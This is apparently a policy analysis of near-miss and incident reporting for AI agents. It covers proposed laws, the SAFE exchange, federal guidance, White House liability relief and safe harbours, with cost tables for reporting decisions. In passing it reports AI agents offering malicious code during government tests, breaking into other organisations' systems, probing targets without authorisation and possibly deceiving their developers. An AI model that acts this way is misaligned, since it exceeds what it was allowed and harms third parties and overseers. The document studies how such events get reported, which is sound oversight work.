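During the UK AI Security Institute's tests, agents offered malicious code to a software project, and the maintainer, a third party, refused it. Under the clause, the model's developer would have had to report this if the code could have done serious enough damage.

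The clause refers to the *developer's* safeguards, so a clerk at the freight company is also a third party. If the clerk stopped an agent from doing something dangerous to the public, the model's developer would have to report it within seven days of finding out, but the freight company would have no duty to report it. The blocked $90,000 payment is far too small to qualify. But if a company that runs a water supply told the developer about a near miss, that could start a federal reporting process. The bill limits how the government and courts could use the report against the developer, but it doesn't set similar limits for the deployer.

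### The argument over mandatory near-miss reports

GovAI wants reporting duties to cover near misses, along with incidents during training, testing and internal use. Its main evidence is that the public learned of the summer's events from independent researchers, companies that agents had broken into, government evaluators and the developers themselves, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws.

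Arnold and Llerena add that a law that requires reports only after mass casualties will give a government little information it wouldn't already have. They also see a circular problem in reporting conditions such as deception. A company may need a long investigation to establish whether a model deceived it, but a report is meant to start that kind of inquiry.

*With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) attributes the break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic to faulty test environments that long-standing security standards would have prevented, and suggests that Congress could set up incident reporting. If Thallam is right, the most useful near-miss reports might be about routine problems such as a badly configured server, which a reporting duty triggered by deception would not cover.

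The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, opposes broad reporting duties. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that the law should require reports only of well-defined incidents, and that companies should share near misses through voluntary channels. The Forum expects broad reporting triggers to bury serious warnings under trivial ones, and vague triggers to produce reports that nobody can compare. It also warns that companies will share less if sharing a warning voluntarily can create a legal duty to report it. The water company's choice under the AI Incident Reporting Act illustrates this problem.

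Arnold and Llerena have a good answer to the complaint about volume. A law can require short reports about many kinds of event and reserve the demanding paperwork for the worst ones. For less urgent events, companies could report periodically instead of within days, and combine similar events without naming anyone. Regulators could drop a kind of event from the list once they understood it.

The Forum's warning about voluntary sharing is harder to answer, because nobody outside its membership can see what a new duty would put at risk. The Forum says that its sharing agreement, signed in March 2025, has led to concrete safety improvements, but it gives no figures. Its members also have an interest in keeping reporting voluntary. The agreement was in force in May 2026, when OpenAI's staff failed to escalate the first warning signs. Those signs never reached OpenAI's own leaders, so they probably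 didn't reach its competitors either. A legal duty might have failed in the same way, unless the prospect of a fine had led OpenAI to train its staff to recognise such events.

Experience in aviation and healthcare suggests that mandatory reporting can produce useful reports. European airlines must report specified near misses, and Pennsylvania's hospitals file hundreds of thousands of reports a year, mostly on events that did no serious harm. But aviation authorities publish lists of what to report, based on decades of accidents. No regulator has a comparable list for AI agents, so a broad duty introduced now would leave developers to decide what to report, much as self-driving car companies did with disengagements.

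Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, fears that sweeping requirements would burden developers and deployers and yield information that isn't "all that useful". In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Thierer calls for a narrower focus on critical incidents and warns that reports could lead to lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national incident database, replies that taking part would help a company show in court that it had acted reasonably. That is convincing if the company fixed the problem it reported, but otherwise the report would help the other side.

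Jeanmarie nonetheless agrees with the Frontier Model Forum on near misses, and would make reporting compulsory only for grave events, such as deaths or disruption of critical infrastructure. So even people who want much more reporting than exists today disagree about whether near-miss reports should be compulsory.

A duty to report would also have less effect than it seems to, because a company can be punished for staying silent only if an outsider finds out. In the first section's example, reporting had a net cost of $210,000 and the loss on discovery was $2 million. With a 1% chance of discovery, silence costs $20,000 on average. A fine of $1 million raises that only to $30,000, so the company still stays silent. A fine of $1 million a day, as in the FRONTIER Act, would raise it to $320,000 after 30 days, and the company would report. But $1 million a day is a maximum, and a court might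 hesitate to impose it for an event that hurt nobody. The AI Incident Reporting Act would also raise the chance of discovery by letting the Commerce Department inspect companies' records.

Neither bill would require the freight company to report, so these figures would not affect it. The EU's rules for high-risk systems will give deployers their own duty to report serious incidents, but bookkeeping is not on the high-risk list, and a payment that never left the bank is not a serious incident.

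## Safe harbours and confidential exchanges proposed for AI agents

No reporting law, in force or pending, would require the freight company to disclose its blocked payment, so outsiders will learn of it only if the company reports it voluntarily. Since August 2026, an industry alliance, three federal agencies, a White House task force and a policy institute have proposed ways to encourage more companies to report. Some proposals offer confidentiality and others leniency, but no deployer can yet get both.

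### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On 4 August the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft plan for the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, which would collect confidential reports about security incidents involving AI, look for recurring failures, and recommend controls. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the drafters. The alliance has more than 120 members, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*. It wants deployers to take part, along with developers, cloud providers, researchers and operators of critical infrastructure, while government agencies could only observe.

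Members would have to report an incident in which an AI system did any of the following:

- It accessed or exploited somebody else's system without authorisation.
- It breached confidential information.
- It kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that the activity was unauthorised.

They would also report certain near misses, presumably events that almost became one of these. The third rule would itself cover some events that harmed nobody, since an agent that keeps probing a live system may never get in. Companies would have to report an event even if the target was mistakenly believed to be simulated. Google's Gemini case from May would therefore have had to be reported, although the exercise was supposed to involve a fictional company.

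The $90,000 payment would probably not qualify, because the bookkeeping agent neither entered another company's system nor exposed a secret. If the agent had found a supplier's password in an email, tried it on the supplier's website and been refused, the freight company's incident would be much more likely to qualify.

Axios and Cybersecurity Dive between them give the proposed deadlines:

| Deadline | Who hears | What they get |
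|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Affected organisations | A warning |
| 72 hours | Customers | Notice of a credible data exposure |
| 4 business days | SAFE | A confidential first report |
| 30 days | The public, when appropriate | A preliminary factual report |
| 90 days | SAFE, presumably | An update on repairs |

These deadlines are short by the standards of 2026. If they ran from when a company learned of an incident, SAFE would have received a report about the Medicare break-in about three weeks before OpenAI emailed the Australian agency. The 30-day public report limits confidentiality, but a member could delay or withhold it for security, legal or investigative reasons, and a cautious lawyer can usually find such a reason.

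Members of SAFE would keep the agent's prompts, its record of actions, its tool calls, and the identities, permissions and credentials it used. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that the scheme follows NASA's aviation reporting system and compared the software around an agent to a flight recorder. NASA's system relies on written accounts, while flight recorders are mainly used by accident investigators. SAFE would try to combine the two approaches. Its reviewers could get better evidence than a pilot's memory, but companies would hand over much more information that could hurt them.

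SAFE would also lack the penalty waiver that gives pilots a reason to report to NASA. It has no formal safe harbour, and the Linux Foundation says SAFE would respect existing legal and regulatory obligations, so a court could presumably still demand a member's report. Members might get some protection from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, if Congress keeps renewing it.

The alliance is counting on companies to take part anyway, because people in cybersecurity are used to sharing threat intelligence. "They want to share," Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios, adding that there had been very little pushback. This may well be true of the companies Soriano talks to. Cybersecurity firms sell protection, and reports about misbehaving agents would help them improve it. Companies that already shared threat intelligence also seem to have kept doing so when the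 2015 law lapsed.

Threat intelligence mostly describes what attackers did, whereas a SAFE report would describe what the company's own agent did. Companies can also easily support a scheme before they are asked to report anything, as the large freight railroads showed in 2023. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that the success of Gold Eagle, the federal clearing house for software flaws, depends on a legal framework for private companies to take part, even though reporting a software flaw is usually less embarrassing than reporting a rogue agent.

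SAFE's membership is a more immediate problem. Cawley (2026) reported in *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* that the alliance launched without OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Those three companies' agents caused most of the summer's known break-ins. SAFE might have heard about the largest one only from its victim, Hugging Face.

The alliance also has limited reach among deployers. Matias and Zhang write that half of the agent tools people had downloaded by early 2026 were designed to operate in unconstrained environments. Many of the people running them have probably never heard of the alliance. SAFE still seems to be a proposal. The Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, has a section for requests for comments, but the alliance does not appear to have announced since August that SAFE is accepting reports.

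### What federal agencies recommend

The voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October cover disclosure, and also include setting criteria and severity scores for near misses and control incidents before they happen. If the criteria are honest, this could stop a manager from deciding afterwards that an awkward event was not "significant". But the agencies list severity scores as an area for future work, so for now each company has to invent its own scale, and nobody can compare one company's "moderate" near miss with another's.

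The agencies also recommend a channel for outsiders to report to a company about its agents, and partnerships with independent auditors and evaluators. The software maintainer who refused malicious code in July could have used such a channel. An auditor who reads logs might do more, because the audit would raise the chance that someone outside the company learns of a near miss (q in the decision rule).

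Guidance of this kind can't waive a fine or block a lawsuit. A customer's lawyer might cite it against a company that ignored it, which would slightly raise S, the loss a company suffers if outsiders discover an event it kept quiet. gHale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, describes the focus as agents on long tasks with little supervision, especially models that are not yet deployed or that run with reduced safeguards. The guidance is therefore not aimed at a company whose bookkeeping agent needs a clerk's approval for every payment.

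In November NIST announced IR 8621, its report on the May workshop. The report covers malfunctions and unintended actions as well as attacks on AI systems, so its scope includes the blocked payment. Its main findings concern gaps. NIST plans to update its general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and to explore new resources for model developers. Its list of future work also includes evidence collection, information sharing and the unsettled question of who is responsible for what.

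If the freight company's agent goes wrong, the company, the software firm that supplied the agent and Anthropic can each reasonably think reporting is somebody else's job.

### The White House offer of leniency

In October the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, threatened developers and offered them nothing. It called reporting a national security obligation, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), but named no penalty for ignoring it. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

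When the task force met again on 12 November, it recommended that federal agencies limit regulatory liability for 12 months, and possibly longer, for companies that report. An unnamed official said the standards for penalising companies after cyber incidents may be outdated and may discourage them from sharing information (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, Bloomberg).

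The meeting was private, and accounts disagree about who would benefit. Constantin's *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (2026) and EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) both draw on Reuters. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a newsletter from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

| Account | Who would get relief | What they would report |
|---|---|---|
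| Eastland | AI companies | Critical incidents |
| Constantin and EconoTimes | Operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy firms | Vulnerabilities and attacks |
| Newsroom America | Companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks | Cybersecurity vulnerabilities and incidents, voluntarily and in good faith |

According to Reuters, the task force discussed reporting standards for developers separately from legal protection for infrastructure operators. The three accounts could all be partly right if officials described several ideas at once. The difference matters because a bank whose own agent nearly wires money to a stranger is the source of the problem, not a victim like a bank that criminals attack with an AI agent. Two of the three accounts seem to describe proposals meant for victims.

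Deployers would therefore get relief if they run critical infrastructure or suffer an attack, but apparently not just because they deploy agents. Some near misses might be reportable as vulnerabilities, since a vulnerability can be found before anyone exploits it. For example, a bank might be able to report that its agent could reach accounts it shouldn't. But if an agent added an extra zero to a payment, there would be no attack and probably no cybersecurity vulnerability to report.

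As described, the relief would come from federal agencies being more lenient in their own enforcement. A federal agency's decision not to penalise a company does not bind a state attorney general or a customer who sues under state law. California sued OpenAI four days after the meeting. Federal leniency would not have stopped that case, and it would not stop the freight company's customers from suing.

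Even the federal part is uncertain. EconoTimes notes that Reuters described a discussion of possible approaches, not an adopted rule or a new legal protection. Each agency would have to change its own policies, and a company would want to know whether a report filed in month 11 stays protected in month 13. Information that companies shared under the 2015 cyber law kept its protection after that law lapsed, and this offer would need a similar promise. Mixed messages add to the uncertainty. Eastland recalls that the Federal Trade Commission raised the threat of legal action over the safety of AI products only days after the companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the end of September.

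### GovAI's pilots and an older proposal for a bond

In its September brief, GovAI recommends pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports, alongside a legal duty to report near misses, independent investigations of the serious ones, and rules on which data developers must preserve. Developers would also have to plan repairs, and somebody would check that they made them. European aviation law has a similar mix of duties and protection. The brief is about rules for frontier developers, so the freight company would benefit only if lawmakers extended the idea.

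It makes sense to call the safe harbours pilots, because nobody has cleanly tested whether legal protection makes companies report. Denmark introduced immunity together with a duty to report, and American factories choose whether to disclose. Suppose 40 companies volunteered for a pilot, and a regulator gave 20 of them, picked at random, protection immediately and the rest a year later. Auditors could then sample logs at all 40 and check what share of the near misses they found were ones the company had already reported. If the share was 30% among protected companies and 10% among the others, protection would probably be the reason. Counting reports would not be enough, since the protected companies might have had more near misses. The result would still apply only to companies willing to be audited.

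*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Brass and co-authors, 2024) proposed a voluntary scheme in which developers would pay a deposit before joining and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith. The recipients of the reports, in government, industry and civil society, could remove a developer's name from damaging information to protect its reputation. If governments made reporting part of a regulatory regime, the researchers proposed a liability safe harbour, public money to analyse the reports, penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and approved auditors to help detect it.

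The deposit addresses a weakness of pledges like the one the freight railroads made, because a company that broke its promise to report would lose money. But someone would have to establish that it hadn't reported. The company would also have less to lose over time as the deposit is returned in stages, unless it kept adding money.

### What the offers would change

The decision rule shows how much each offer would change the incentive to report. The earlier hypothetical company has a 1% chance of discovery and would lose $2 million if discovered, so staying silent costs it $20,000 on average. A report costs $20,000 to prepare and brings $10,000 in private benefits. The company expects to lose $200,000 after reporting (R), made up of $40,000 in federal penalties, $20,000 in state penalties, $80,000 from private lawsuits and $60,000 from lost customers. This split is invented, and most near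 misses would involve smaller penalties.

| Offer | Assumed effect | R | Net cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $200,000 | $210,000 | $20,000 |
| White House relief | Removes federal penalties | $160,000 | $170,000 | $20,000 |
| Complete legal safe harbour | Removes all penalties and lawsuits | $60,000 | $70,000 | $20,000 |
| Confidential exchange without legal protection | 10% chance that the report gets out | $20,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |
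| Confidential exchange with complete legal safe harbour | Both of the above | $6,000 | $16,000 | $20,000 |
| $1 million bond | Company forfeits it if caught silent | $200,000 | $210,000 | $30,000 |

Reporting costs a company less than staying silent only if the report is both confidential and legally protected. Confidentiality accounts for most of the saving because it keeps the report from customers, who can leave even if the company is legally protected. This supports SAFE's basic design but counts against its 30-day public report, at least for near misses. If every report became public, the chance of the public finding out would rise from 10% to 100%, and reporting would lose its advantage.

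The combined scheme also makes reporting worthwhile by only a small margin. A company that reports in confidence gives up most of the public credit it could earn. If the lost credit were worth $5,000 of its $10,000 private benefit, the net cost of reporting would rise to $21,000, and the company would stay silent again. A scheme could offset this loss by sending members analysis they can use, such as the tests and detection rules that the Linux Foundation hopes SAFE will publish. But if SAFE gives those to everybody, a company won't have to report anything to get them.

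SAFE's evidence requirements would raise the cost of a report, c, unless the company already kept good logs. The federal practices are not in the table because they barely change the figures. They might lower c by getting a company to prepare in advance, and audits could raise q if companies agreed to them. GovAI's package would probably change the figures the most, because a safe harbour would lower R, a legal duty would raise S, and independent investigations would raise q.

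A bond alone does little when discovery is so unlikely. Even with the complete legal safe harbour, the bond would have to exceed $5 million to offset the $50,000 difference between reporting and silence. Few freight companies would lock up that much money to join a voluntary scheme.

### Does a safe harbour excuse negligence?

Critics worry that companies will use a safe harbour to escape the consequences of carelessness. In *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, the privacy group EPIC objects on similar grounds to a Senate bill on telecommunications security. EPIC calls it dangerous to limit technology firms' liability and weaken state enforcement while AI is uncovering security flaws at an alarming rate. The bill isn't about reporting by AI companies, but a broad safe harbour for agents would invite the same complaint.

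A report by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, examines harms caused by AI agents, such as unauthorised purchases. One of its conclusions, as D'Souza summarises it in *New Report Explores Liability for Agentic AI*, is that the liability safe harbours now before Congress and state legislatures could fail to deliver meaningful governance in return for the immunity they would give companies.

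For near misses, the objection is stronger if the same fault later hurts someone, because a near miss alone has no victim to deprive of anything. Suppose the freight company reports the blocked payment in March but doesn't fix the agent, and in September the agent sends a customer's refund to a stranger. The March report is the best evidence that the company knew about the fault, and a generous safe harbour would keep it out of court.

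The usual reply is to protect the report but not the facts in it, roughly as US patient safety law does for hospitals. The freight company's customer could then demand the original logs and the clerk's emails from March, and question managers under oath about what they knew. This works only if the logs still exist, so the company should have to preserve them in exchange for protection. The law would also need a clear rule about which documents count as part of the report. Otherwise a company could put every awkward document into the report and withhold them all.

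Another safeguard is to exclude some conduct from protection. Aviation and environmental schemes refuse leniency for deliberate violations, and some also exclude gross negligence or serious harm. A scheme for agents could do the same, but exclusions make protection less certain. If the company in the example thought it had a 30% chance of losing its legal protection, R under the safe harbour alone would rise from $60,000 to $102,000. Excluding ordinary negligence would create more uncertainty, since people can usually describe a near miss as careless in hindsight. Excluding only recklessness and deliberate concealment would protect more careless companies, but more of them would be willing to report.

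A reporting deadline can prevent a company from waiting until a journalist calls and then claiming protection. The deadline should probably run from when the company discovers a near miss, not from when it happened. Otherwise, a company that searched last year's logs would get no protection for any near misses it found, and would have less reason to search.

None of this stops a company from reporting a fault without making a lasting fix, as Southwest Airlines did. Protection could therefore end if the company doesn't make a repair within a set time. SAFE's 90-day update and the follow-up that GovAI recommends would be natural points to check for the repair. However, only companies that report would face this deadline. Penalizing companies more heavily if they never looked for a problem, as Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest, would reduce that disadvantage.

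One option in the report that D'Souza describes is a no-fault scheme, which would compensate people quickly without making them prove who was to blame. The customer who lost the refund would be paid whether or not the March report came out, so keeping it confidential would do that customer less harm. But if every company paid the same amount into the scheme, a careless one would have less reason to fix its agents. Charging companies according to their record would restore some of that incentive, as long as the charge depended on misdirected payments and not on the near misses they had reported.
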